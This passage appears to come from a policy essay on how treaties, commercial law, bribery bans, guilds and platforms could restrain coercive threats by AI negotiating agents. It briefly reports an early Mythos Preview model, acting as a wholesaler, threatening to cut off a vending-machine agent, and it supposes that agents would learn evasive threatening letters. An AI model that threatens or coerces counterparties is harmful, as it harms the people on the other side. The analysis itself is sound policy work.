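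During the negotiations over Article 52, a group of mostly developing countries wanted it to cover economic and political pressure too. Western governments objected that almost any treaty might then be open to challenge. The conference left such pressure out of the article and condemned it in a separate, non-binding declaration.

A similar rule for AI could cancel any agreement between states that one side's agent obtained by a binding threat. The rule would suit automated bargaining because agents can keep a complete record of the talks, something Iceland could not produce. In the worked example, B gains 10 by threatening A. If there is an even chance that the deal is later cancelled and the two return to an equal split, B's expected gain falls to 5. But the rule can't help when the demand is for an action and there is no agreement to cancel, as when a government changes its foreign policy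 to get its exports moving again. It also doesn't help the target if the talks fail.

### Gunboats and unpaid debts

An older convention shows how states gave up one kind of coercion. In December 1902, Britain, Germany and Italy blockaded Venezuela's ports over unpaid debts and damages owed to their citizens. Argentina's foreign minister, Luis María Drago, wrote to the US government that a public debt should never justify armed intervention in an American country. Venezuela agreed to set aside part of its customs revenue and submit the dispute to arbitration. In 1904 a tribunal at The Hague ruled that the three blockading countries should be paid before creditors that had not used force, which rewarded the blockade.

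The Drago-Porter Convention of 1907, named after Drago and the American delegate Horace Porter, was meant to end this. In the text published by the US State Department, the parties agree not to use armed force to recover contract debts that one government claims from another on behalf of its citizens. The convention doesn't mention threats, and it still allows a creditor to use force if the debtor refuses arbitration, blocks it, or ignores the result.

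The exception reduces what a threat can gain. Suppose that B may threaten A only if A refuses arbitration, and that both expect an arbitrator to split the 100 equally. A can always agree to arbitrate, so B can exploit at most the burden of arbitration. If arbitration costs A 6 and B 2, it would leave them with 44 and 48 after failed talks, and by Nash's rule they settle on 48 and 52. A loses 2, compared with 10 under an ordinary threat.

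Drago had wanted a rule without exceptions, and several Latin American governments disliked a convention that seemed to authorise force against them in some circumstances. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention respecting the limitation of the employment of force* shows that Argentina, Chile and Colombia signed it but lists no ratification for any of them. Britain and Germany ratified it.

The practice faded gradually. In 1913 Britain sent a warship to press Guatemala to resume payments on its bonds, and Guatemala gave in. American marines occupied Haiti in 1915 and took control of its customs revenue, but Washington justified this mainly by the disorder there, so the convention was no obstacle. When most Latin American governments defaulted in the 1930s, no creditor sent a fleet. The convention probably explains only part of this change, because the largest creditor by then was the United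 States, which was giving up military intervention in the region for broader political reasons.

Arbitration worked for debts because a contract states what the borrower owes. An arbitrator deciding how two states should divide a fishing ground or next year's supply of chips would have much less guidance. An exception like Drago-Porter's would therefore be better suited to AI agents that enforce existing agreements than to agents that negotiate new ones.

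### A ban that allows no exceptions

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which the UN adopted in 2017, removes the exemption that the 1996 opinion left open. Its members promise never, under any circumstances, to use nuclear weapons or threaten to use them. More than 70 states have joined, but none of them has nuclear weapons or belongs to NATO, which relies on American nuclear weapons for its defence.

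Nearly all members of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons have never had nuclear weapons, so they lost little by promising not to threaten to use them. The treaty doesn't bind any state that has them. At their first meeting, in June 2022, the members condemned all nuclear threats, open or implied, but didn't name Russia, which had made several since invading Ukraine four months earlier.

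A treaty that banned AI threats without exception would probably attract the same kind of members as the nuclear treaty. It could still be useful if it made AI threats look disreputable, as supporters of the nuclear treaty hope it will do for nuclear threats, but that is likely to take decades.

### Economic threats and the EU's answer

No general treaty forbids a state to threaten another's trade. Customary international law forbids states to coerce each other over matters each is free to decide for itself, but in the 1986 Nicaragua case the International Court of Justice refused to treat an American trade embargo as a breach of that rule.

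The European Union has instead tried to deter economic threats through possible retaliation. In 2021 China informally cut off trade with Lithuania after it allowed Taiwan to open an office there. According to the German Marshall Fund's *The EU's Anti Coercion Instrument*, this was the immediate reason for the Anti-Coercion Instrument, a regulation the EU adopted in 2023. It covers any foreign country that restricts trade or investment, or threatens to, in order to make the EU or a member state change a policy. The European Commission investigates the conduct, and the member states then decide by a weighted majority whether it is coercion, so no single government can veto the decision. If talks fail, the EU can restrict the country's trade, investment and access to public contracts.

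The instrument doesn't need the other side's consent, which makes it attractive to a lone adopter. In the earlier example, A loses 30 and B loses 10 if B attacks, and A settles for 40. Suppose A will retaliate, which takes another 20 from B and 10 from A. If talks failed, A would now lose 40 and B would lose 30, so A gets 45. If retaliation hurt both sides equally, A would still get only 40. If B thought there was only a one-in-four chance that A would retaliate, A would get about 41.

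In January 2026 the EU had to decide whether to use its Anti-Coercion Instrument. President Trump, who wanted the United States to take over Greenland, a self-governing territory of Denmark, threatened tariffs on eight European countries that opposed him. Ma (2026) reported that exports from Denmark, Norway, Sweden, France, Germany, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and Finland would face a 10% tariff from 1 February. Bruegel's *The end of the Turnberry truce* (2026) reported that the rate would rise to 25% from 1 June, and found it hard to think of a clearer case of economic coercion.

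Classifying the threat as coercion was easy because Trump had stated the demand. He had presented his earlier tariff threats as disputes about trade deficits (Euronews, 2026). Coercion is much harder to show in such cases, since he might have wanted the tariffs anyway.

President Macron of France pushed for the instrument, but four days after the threat the Associated Press (2026) reported that most EU governments were still sceptical. Only six of the eight threatened countries belong to the EU, so the other 21 members would have had to risk a trade war over tariffs aimed at other countries. Norway and the United Kingdom, as non-members, had no claim to protection under the instrument.

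The procedure was also slow. The Commission can take up to four months to investigate, and the governments then normally have eight weeks to decide, but Trump had given the Europeans 15 days. Von Daniels (2026) suggested in *Positioning the Anti-Coercion Instrument in the Greenland Crisis* that the EU could also respond with targeted sanctions, since its military options were limited.

Trump dropped the tariffs within a week, after talks with NATO's secretary general. The EU had been preparing countermeasures, but share prices had also fallen and NATO was offering talks about Arctic security, so it is impossible to tell how much the instrument influenced his decision. After the threat was gone, the German Marshall Fund still described the instrument as untested.

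The outcome also depended on Trump's freedom to change his mind. If he had handed the tariffs to an automatic system that nobody could stop, Europe's preparations could have affected only what happened after the tariffs took effect on 1 February. A procedure for raising the threatener's costs can deter a binding threat only if it is visibly under way before the threatener commits.

### Drafting a rule for AI

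A ban on giving AI systems irrevocable power to launch weapons would avoid many of the arguments over Article 2(4), and states could extend it to other means of coercion. An investigator would have to determine whether a person could still stop the system, which is difficult to check but has a definite answer. They wouldn't need to decide whether a troop movement was an implied threat or who started the dispute.

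Governments would still ask for an exemption for deterrence. They could argue that an automatic response protects them from a surprise attack, as the Soviet Union did with its Dead Hand system. The 1996 test would give them some support, because it lets a state threaten to strike back if striking back would be lawful.

One possible compromise is to exempt only threats that demand that the other side not attack. But these threats are hard to distinguish from others. The United States could describe its 1962 demand that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba either as preventing an attack or as forcing a rival to give something up. Exempting deterrent threats would also not reduce the risk of false alarms, which are most dangerous in systems that retaliate automatically.

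A rule would also have to specify whose threats it covers. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter binds states, so it doesn't cover a threat made by a private company's agent unless a government is behind the agent. States already use hackers and militias whose actions they can deny, and an AI agent would be easier to disown than either. A treaty could make each state responsible for the agents it runs and for any company agents it knowingly allows to threaten other governments.

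Someone also has to respond when a state breaks the rule. Any of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto action against itself or its friends, and they include the two countries with the most advanced AI. An AI treaty could require an outside panel to publish a finding within days of a complaint, without waiting for governments to vote. The panel couldn't punish anyone, but a quick finding would make it harder for other governments to stay silent, and it could trigger trade penalties that members had agreed on in advance.

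## Commercial law on coercion and bribery

A company that gives in to a competitor's threat can ask a court to undo the deal, and prosecutors can sometimes charge whoever made the threat. A threatened state lacks these remedies. The commercial rules against coercion have survived in fiercely competitive markets, largely because every company has to obey them.

### Duress and extortion

American judges often follow the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of contract law by the American Law Institute. Under its rules on duress, a party can cancel a contract if the other side got it to agree through an improper threat that left no reasonable alternative. A threat to commit a crime is always improper. So is a threat that leads to unfair terms, if carrying it out would hurt the target without significantly benefiting the party that made it. This second rule is very close to the strict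 definition of a threat. It would probably cover the first chip company's sabotage, even though anyone may buy advertisements and freight capacity.

In 1971 New York's highest court ruled, by four votes to three, that Loral could recover price increases its supplier had forced on it. Loral was building radar sets for the US Navy with parts from Austin Instrument, which stopped deliveries and demanded higher prices and a second order. Loral paid after the other approved suppliers it asked could not deliver in time. It won partly because Austin had already promised to deliver. A supplier without such a contract can usually stop whenever it likes, so the law might not have helped the vending-machine agent whose wholesaler, an early version of Mythos Preview, threatened to cut it off.

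Cancellation alone is a weak deterrent because it only returns the threatener to the deal it would have reached anyway. In the worked example, B gains 10 by threatening A. If A sues and wins one time in five, B still gains 8 on average. The threat stops being worthwhile only if B must also pay more than 40 each time it loses.

Criminal law can supply that extra deterrent. Extortion under the federal Hobbs Act, which carries up to 20 years in prison, includes obtaining property through the wrongful use of fear, and courts have accepted that fear of economic loss can count. The word "wrongful" leaves room for argument, since ordinary hard bargaining also makes people afraid of losing money. New York's law more specifically covers demands for property backed by a threat to do something that would not materially benefit the speaker but is meant to materially harm someone's business.

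Prosecutors normally have to show that a person intended the extortion. An owner who told a purchasing agent only to get the best price may not have intended any. Duress law largely avoids this problem, because a claim depends on what the victim faced and whether the victim had a way out. A victim can cancel a contract even if an outsider made the threat, unless the other party didn't know about it and has already relied on the deal in good faith.

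A company gives up no advantage by obeying laws against coercion and bribery as long as its competitors answer to the same courts. Within one legal system, a developer that ships agents that cannot make threats is mostly keeping its customers out of legal trouble. Being the only developer to adopt the restriction becomes a disadvantage again when the other side is anonymous or operates from a country whose courts won't help.

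### Debt collectors

Debt collection law regulates threats more closely than almost any other law. The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act of 1977, as published by GovInfo, forbids collectors from threatening any action that they cannot legally take or do not intend to take. For example, a collector may not threaten someone with jail over a $300 credit card debt, or threaten a lawsuit that nobody plans to file.

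A debt collector may not bluff, but it may threaten a lawsuit that it will bring, even one that would cost more than the debt is worth. This is nearly the opposite of a restriction on AI threats, under which an agent can bluff but cannot bind itself to carry out a threat. The debt-collection rule protects debtors from lies, but it also gives them more reason to believe the threats that remain. A similar law for AI agents would stop empty threats and make binding ones more effective.

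Collectors have also found wording that stays within the rule. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Eastern District of New York Holds That Reference to the Possibility* (2021) describes a letter headed "Pre-Legal Notice", which told a debtor that a law firm would review her account for "possible legal options" if she didn't pay. The court held that this did not threaten imminent action. In the Seventh Circuit's *Owusumensah v. Cavalry Portfolio Servs., LLC* (2016), consumers argued that collectors had broken the rule by filing lawsuits they never meant to take to trial. The appeals court rejected the claim. An AI agent trained on which letters bring in money would probably discover phrasing like the letter's quickly.

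The act does solve one problem from the repeated game, where victims who gave in had little reason to speak up. A debtor can sue without proving a loss and recover up to $1,000 plus lawyer's fees. This gives people a reason to report even threats that did them little harm, and gives lawyers a reason to look for such people.

### A rule that lawyers dropped

Suppose a shop owner discovers that a bookkeeper has stolen $50,000, and the owner's lawyer writes that the bookkeeper can either repay the money or explain the theft to the police. The lawyer could face discipline for this letter under the model code that the American Bar Association (ABA) adopted in 1969, which barred lawyers from threatening criminal charges solely to gain an advantage in a civil matter. The New York State Bar Association quotes the reason given at the time, that criminal law exists to protect society as a whole and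 that using it to force someone to settle a private claim subverts it.

When the association replaced the code with its Model Rules in 1983, it left the ban out. According to the North Carolina State Bar's *When May a Lawyer Threaten the Other Party with Criminal Prosecution*, the drafters thought it was too broad and redundant, since other rules already prohibited extortion and abusive threats. The association's ethics committee said in 1992 that a lawyer may raise the possibility of prosecution to win relief to which the client is entitled, if the charges are well founded and arise from the same matter as the civil claim. The committee added, in a passage quoted in the New York Legal Ethics Reporter's *Revisiting N.Y. Rule on Threats of Criminal Prosecution*, that a general ban would stop lawyers from representing their clients zealously.

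After the change, New York kept enforcing the old rule. Illinois extended the ban to threats of professional discipline, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Professional Conduct Advisory Opinion*. The D.C. Bar reports that states that dropped the rule disagreed about what its absence meant. Some, including Alaska, concluded that lawyers may now openly make the threats it had banned. Others concluded that the rule was dropped only because nearly everything it covered was already improper.

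Competition is not among the published reasons. A client generally needs a lawyer licensed in the state where the case is, so lawyers under a strict rule seldom compete with lawyers under a loose one. The rule failed because it also banned threats that many lawyers thought were justified, while the narrower ban on extortion survived nearly everywhere. A developer could easily make the same mistake. If an AI purchasing agent finds that a supplier has shipped counterfeit chips, the agent's owner will want it to ask for a refund and mention the fraud authorities, and will be annoyed if it can't.

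### The American ban on foreign bribery

Foreign rivals are harder to restrict. The law on foreign bribery is the closest thing to an experiment in what happens when one country restricts only its own companies. After the Watergate scandal, more than 400 American companies admitted to questionable payments, many of them to foreign officials. Congress responded in 1977 with the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA), which made it a crime for American companies to bribe foreign officials to win business.

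When Congress passed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act in 1977, no other country had such a law, and German companies could even deduct foreign bribes from their taxes. American companies complained that they were losing contracts to competitors who could still pay bribes. Congress softened the act in 1988 but kept the ban. Gutterman argues in *Easier Done Than Said* that a decade of pressure from otherwise powerful groups did not achieve more because the companies would have had to defend bribery in public, which was harder than paying bribes. Anyone who wants a restriction on AI threats dropped may have the same difficulty, particularly if the threats would look ugly in a newspaper report.

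A simple auction shows what the companies stood to lose. Firms A and B want a contract worth 120 to A and 100 to B, and an official gives it to whichever firm pays the larger bribe. If neither is allowed to pay, the official picks at random.

| | A's expected gain | B's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| **Both may bribe** | 20 | 0 |
| **Only B may bribe** | 0 | nearly 100 |
| **Neither may bribe** | 60 | 50 |

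When both may bribe, A pays just over 100 to outbid B and keeps 20. If only A's country bans bribery, B wins with a token payment. Both firms do better under a common ban than when both may bribe, because the money no longer goes to the official. But either would gain by breaking the ban alone, so this is a prisoner's dilemma, like the worked example when p is low. These incentives also explain why American companies had reason to campaign both for other countries to adopt the ban and for their own government to relax it.

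Arbatskaya and Mialon (2020), in *The Impact of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act*, reach similar results with a fuller model, in which an American and a foreign firm compete for contracts in a host country. Banning only the American firm from bribing makes it less competitive, and either the foreign firm bribes more or total investment falls. Banning both firms from bribing reduces total bribery and, in very corrupt countries, increases investment.

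### Measuring the loss

*Forbidden Payment* (1995), by the economist James Hines, found that four indicators of American business activity in countries where bribery was common, including investment and aircraft exports, fell sharply after 1977. Hines concluded that the law had weakened American companies' competitive position without significantly reducing the importance of bribery in international business. By this account, the ban failed the exploitation test and did little to benefit anyone else.

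Others have questioned the first half of that conclusion. As Wei (2000) describes, Hines inferred the law's effect from American investment, so his result does not show whether investors from countries without a ban avoided corruption just as much. *How Taxing is Corruption on International Investors?* (Wei, 2000) compared investment from 12 source countries in 45 host countries. An increase in corruption from Singapore's level to Mexico's reduced investment by as much as raising the tax rate on multinational companies by 50 percentage points. American investors avoided corruption, but not necessarily more than the average investor from other rich countries did. If the ban had put American companies at a large and lasting disadvantage, they should have avoided it more.

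The two findings could both be true. Hines measured a change after the law passed, while Wei compared investors from different countries, and American companies might have retreated at first and then recovered. But the government rarely enforced the law. *The Political Economy of the FCPA* (2017) counts only 52 enforcement actions by the end of 2000, little more than two a year. Managers may still have feared prison enough to avoid bribe-prone countries, especially when the law was new, but a sharp fall in business is a surprisingly strong reaction to so little enforcement. Comparing the years before and after 1977 also picks up the effects of anything else that went wrong in those countries.

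There is therefore evidence of exploitation, but it is disputed. It is probably strongest for large, specialised contracts. *The OECD Anti Bribery Convention* (2024) notes that bribes are easier to hide in deals such as infrastructure and defence projects than in trade in standard goods.

### Binding the competitors

In 1997 the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and a few other countries signed a convention requiring each of them to make foreign bribery a crime. The convention took effect in February 1999, according to *Corruption and Cross-Border Investment*. The United States had pressed for it with the support of American companies, an example of the California effect. Congress also amended the FCPA in 1998 so that prosecutors could charge foreign companies whose bribery had some connection, often a modest one, to the United States.

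Brewster's *Enforcing the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act* (2017) describes an "enforcement explosion" after two decades of "enforcement silence". In 2008 Siemens, a German company, agreed to pay $1.6 billion to American and German authorities for bribing officials in several countries. Sunlight Foundation's *Influence Abroad* (2016) also finds that prosecutions became common only once international agreements were in place, which suggests that the American government had been unwilling to enforce the Act strictly while only its own companies faced such a ban.

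Christensen, Maffett and Rauter (2020) studied the increase in enforcement from the mid-2000s in *Policeman for the World*. Investment in countries with a high risk of corruption fell at least as much among non-American companies as among American ones. They conclude that enforcing the law abroad helped put companies on more equal terms. This is encouraging for restrictions on AI threats, because one country achieved this mainly by controlling access to a market that everyone wanted to enter.

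But companies from countries outside the convention remained free to pay bribes. Jensen and Malesky (2018) studied foreign companies in Vietnam after members began enforcing the convention more seriously, around 2010. Bribery fell sharply among companies from member countries and rose about as sharply among the rest. China and India have never joined. A pact on AI threats that left out a major developer's home country could likewise change which agents make the threats without much changing the number of victims.

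Enforcement was also very uneven among the members. *Making Bribery Profitable Again?* (Crippa, Malesky and Picci, 2025) reports that American authorities brought 59% of all foreign bribery cases against companies worldwide between 2000 and 2018. More than 40 countries had formally accepted the rule by 2018.

### The pause of February 2025

On 10 February 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to stop opening FCPA cases for 180 days. He cited harm to American economic competitiveness (Weiss, 2025, *Trump pauses enforcement of foreign bribery law*), as companies had in the 1980s. The order also required the attorney general to write new guidelines that would put American interests first.

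Crippa and colleagues used the announcement, which few investors had expected, to test this complaint. If the law burdened all American multinationals, all their shares should have risen. They compared 261 companies that had faced FCPA investigations or penalties with 236 similar companies that never had. On the day of the order, the first group's shares rose by an average of 0.69 percentage points more than expected, adding about $39 billion to their combined value. The second group's shares did not react. Foreign companies with American listings, such as Toyota and Siemens, also gained, which weakens the claim that the law mainly held back American companies.

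Crippa and colleagues read the result as a sign that investors expected bribery to become more profitable. Investors may instead have expected companies under investigation to escape fines for things they had already done, a simpler explanation that fits the data about as well. Twelve of the companies were under investigation when the order came, and their shares gained about 4.2 points over the week, far more than the rest. The average past target gained about $160 million, close to the average fine of $150 million. Neither reading gives much support to the idea that law-abiding companies had been losing business on a large scale, though share prices on one day can't rule it out.

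The Justice Department ended the pause on 9 June 2025 with new guidelines, according to Arnold & Porter's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026). Prosecutors were to concentrate on bribery linked to drug cartels, national security, serious misconduct, and bribery that had harmed identifiable American companies. This last priority moves a general ban closer to conditional restraint, enforced most readily against those who harm American companies. Crippa and colleagues worry that prosecutors might pursue foreign companies while sparing American ones, and that other governments would then stop cooperating.

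The department also ended four deferred prosecution agreements, under which companies avoid trial by meeting certain conditions, and closed about half of its open matters, according to Freshfields' *A Trial That Went Forward*. The department brought seven actions in 2025, only two of them against companies. WilmerHale's *FCPA Year-in-Review* (2026) calls this the lowest level since the firm began counting in 2010. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which shares responsibility for the law, brought no new cases.

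The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act remains in force in 2026, but the Justice Department has brought few cases against companies. McBride, in *The State Of FCPA Enforcement*, found one corporate case on the department's list for the year. In July, the American company Scoular agreed to pay more than $10 million because its customs brokers had paid Mexican officials more than $400,000 to overlook problems with shipments. Some of that money reached people connected with cartels. Prosecutors still pursue individuals, and in October a former sales manager at an aircraft maintenance company pleaded guilty to a bribery conspiracy, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026*. The National Law Review's *DOJ Corporate Fraud Enforcement* notes that foreign corruption is still among the department's stated priorities. Nephew (2026), in *A Year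 Later*, argues that the pause and staff cuts have nevertheless weakened American enforcement and the country's leadership against corruption.

The United States kept its ban on foreign bribery for 20 years while it was alone, then suspended enforcement when more than 40 other countries had the same rule. That order is odd if restrictions fail because rivals don't share them. The ban may have survived its early years because the government barely enforced it, so it cost companies little. A rule can last a long time this way without restraining anyone. The later suspension suggests that wide membership alone doesn't make an agreement secure, particularly if one state does most of the enforcement and starts to see it as a handicap.

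### How bribery differs from threats

A bribe is an offer that benefits the official who takes it and harms other bidders and the public, who usually don't know about it. Both parties want to keep it secret, which is why governments need investigators and informers. The target of a binding threat knows about it at once and often has good reason to complain. A ban on threats should therefore be easier to police than a ban on bribes, wherever the target has somewhere to take its complaint.

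The losses also differ. A company that won't bribe may lose the whole contract, whereas A in the worked example gives up only 10 of the 50 it would otherwise get. But the company keeps what it had before, while one that refuses to give in to a threat may end up with less than it started with. Bribery law is therefore more informative about losing business than about suffering attacks.

Coercion and bribery overlap when an official demands the bribe. On 16 November 2026 the Justice Department announced its first charges under a 2023 law against foreign officials who demand bribes (Steptoe, *DOJ Brings First Charges Under The Foreign Extortion Prevention Act*, 2026). The indictment alleges that Honduras's consul general in Atlanta required a Tennessee company to pay for each customer it brought to the consulate, and withheld appointments when it did not pay. The company had previously arranged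 appointments without paying, so if the allegation is true, she threatened to make it worse off unless it paid.

In such cases the FCPA works as a commitment to refuse. A manager who would go to prison for paying can tell an official so, which gives the official less reason to ask. This is an example of Schelling's idea that being unable to comply can strengthen a bargaining position. A developer could do something similar by building agents that can't give in to extortion. The protection depends on the official believing in the penalty, and the 2025 pause in enforcement can't have strengthened that belief.

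### Merchants without a court above them

Medieval merchants had no international court to appeal to when a foreign ruler seized their goods. *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement* (Greif, Milgrom and Weingast, 1994) argues that merchant guilds solved this problem by making boycotts work.

Suppose a town collects tolls worth 1 a year from each of 200 foreign merchants, and its ruler values next year's income at 90% of this year's. If he seizes goods worth 15 from one merchant and only that merchant stops coming, he loses future tolls worth 9, so the robbery pays. If 20 merchants stop coming, he loses future tolls worth 180. The merchants therefore need to act together, but they are tempted to break a boycott because scarcity raises prices in the town and the ruler offers special privileges to anyone who comes back. In Greif and colleagues' account, a guild had to be able to punish members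 who broke a boycott.

The Hanseatic League, an association of mostly German trading towns, enforced a trade embargo by threatening to expel any member town that broke it. The League moved its trade out of Flanders in 1358 after disputes with Bruges, and Flanders gave way two years later. Without the threat of expulsion, a town could have made a fortune by being the only one still trading there.

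Later economists have disputed parts of this account. Von der Fehr and Harbord (2011), in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, argue that guilds didn't need to punish their own members because restricting who could join was enough. *Social Capital and Collusion* treats guilds as a form of collusion. An association strong enough to discipline a ruler can also keep out competitors and raise prices. Neither objection undermines the main lesson, since in both accounts the merchants gained their power by being organised.

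Milgrom, North and Weingast studied a different problem, how traders who rarely meet the same person twice can trust each other. A trader's reputation in the whole group can keep him honest, but only if others can find out about it. In their model, based on medieval trade fairs, a private judge records who has cheated and refused to pay compensation. Traders pay to consult the records before they deal with anyone, and only those who have paid may bring a complaint. The judge has no police, but cheats pay compensation because otherwise nobody will trade with them.

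### Platforms, insurers and payment networks

An agent that cannot make threats can refuse to deal, so it can join a boycott, but someone has to tell it whom to avoid. In a market where traders don't know each other, companies that many agents already depend on would be well suited to do this.

An online marketplace could ban agents that make binding threats, and enforce the ban by keeping transcripts of negotiations and suspending offenders. Like a national ban, this could make a restricted agent the better choice for owners who use one agent everywhere. A single marketplace that sets terms for its own users also runs less antitrust risk than competing companies that agree on a boycott. But both sides can negotiate elsewhere, and the marketplace may be reluctant to expel a customer who brings in a lot of business.

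Payment networks already keep records similar to the private judge's. When a bank stops processing card payments for a shop because of fraud or another serious breach, it reports the shop to a list that Mastercard maintains, and other banks check the list before accepting a new shop. An entry normally lasts five years. A similar list of agents, or preferably of their owners, could record proven extortion. It would not affect payments locked in a smart contract, because those don't need a bank.

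Insurers could refuse to cover a business whose agents can lock in threats, or charge it more. They also have experience insuring potential victims. In *Kidnap* (2019), the political economist Anja Shortland describes how the few insurers that cover kidnapping keep ransoms down, because a large ransom in one case raises demands in the next. An insurer covering many companies against AI extortion would have the same reason to discourage large settlements. But this coverage could also make things worse, since a company that knows its insurer will pay has less reason to resist.

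There is little evidence yet that any of these businesses does this for AI agents. In 2025 Visa and Mastercard introduced systems that help online shops recognise approved shopping agents and confirm that a customer authorised the purchase. The systems are meant to prevent fraud and don't govern how agents bargain, although a network that can approve an agent can also withdraw its approval. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company, claiming that its shopping agent visited Amazon's site disguised as an ordinary browser. The lawsuit shows that a large platform will try to keep out an agent it dislikes, and that agents may not identify themselves. But Amazon was protecting its own shop, and a platform that earns commission on every sale may see no reason to object when one customer's agent bullies another's.
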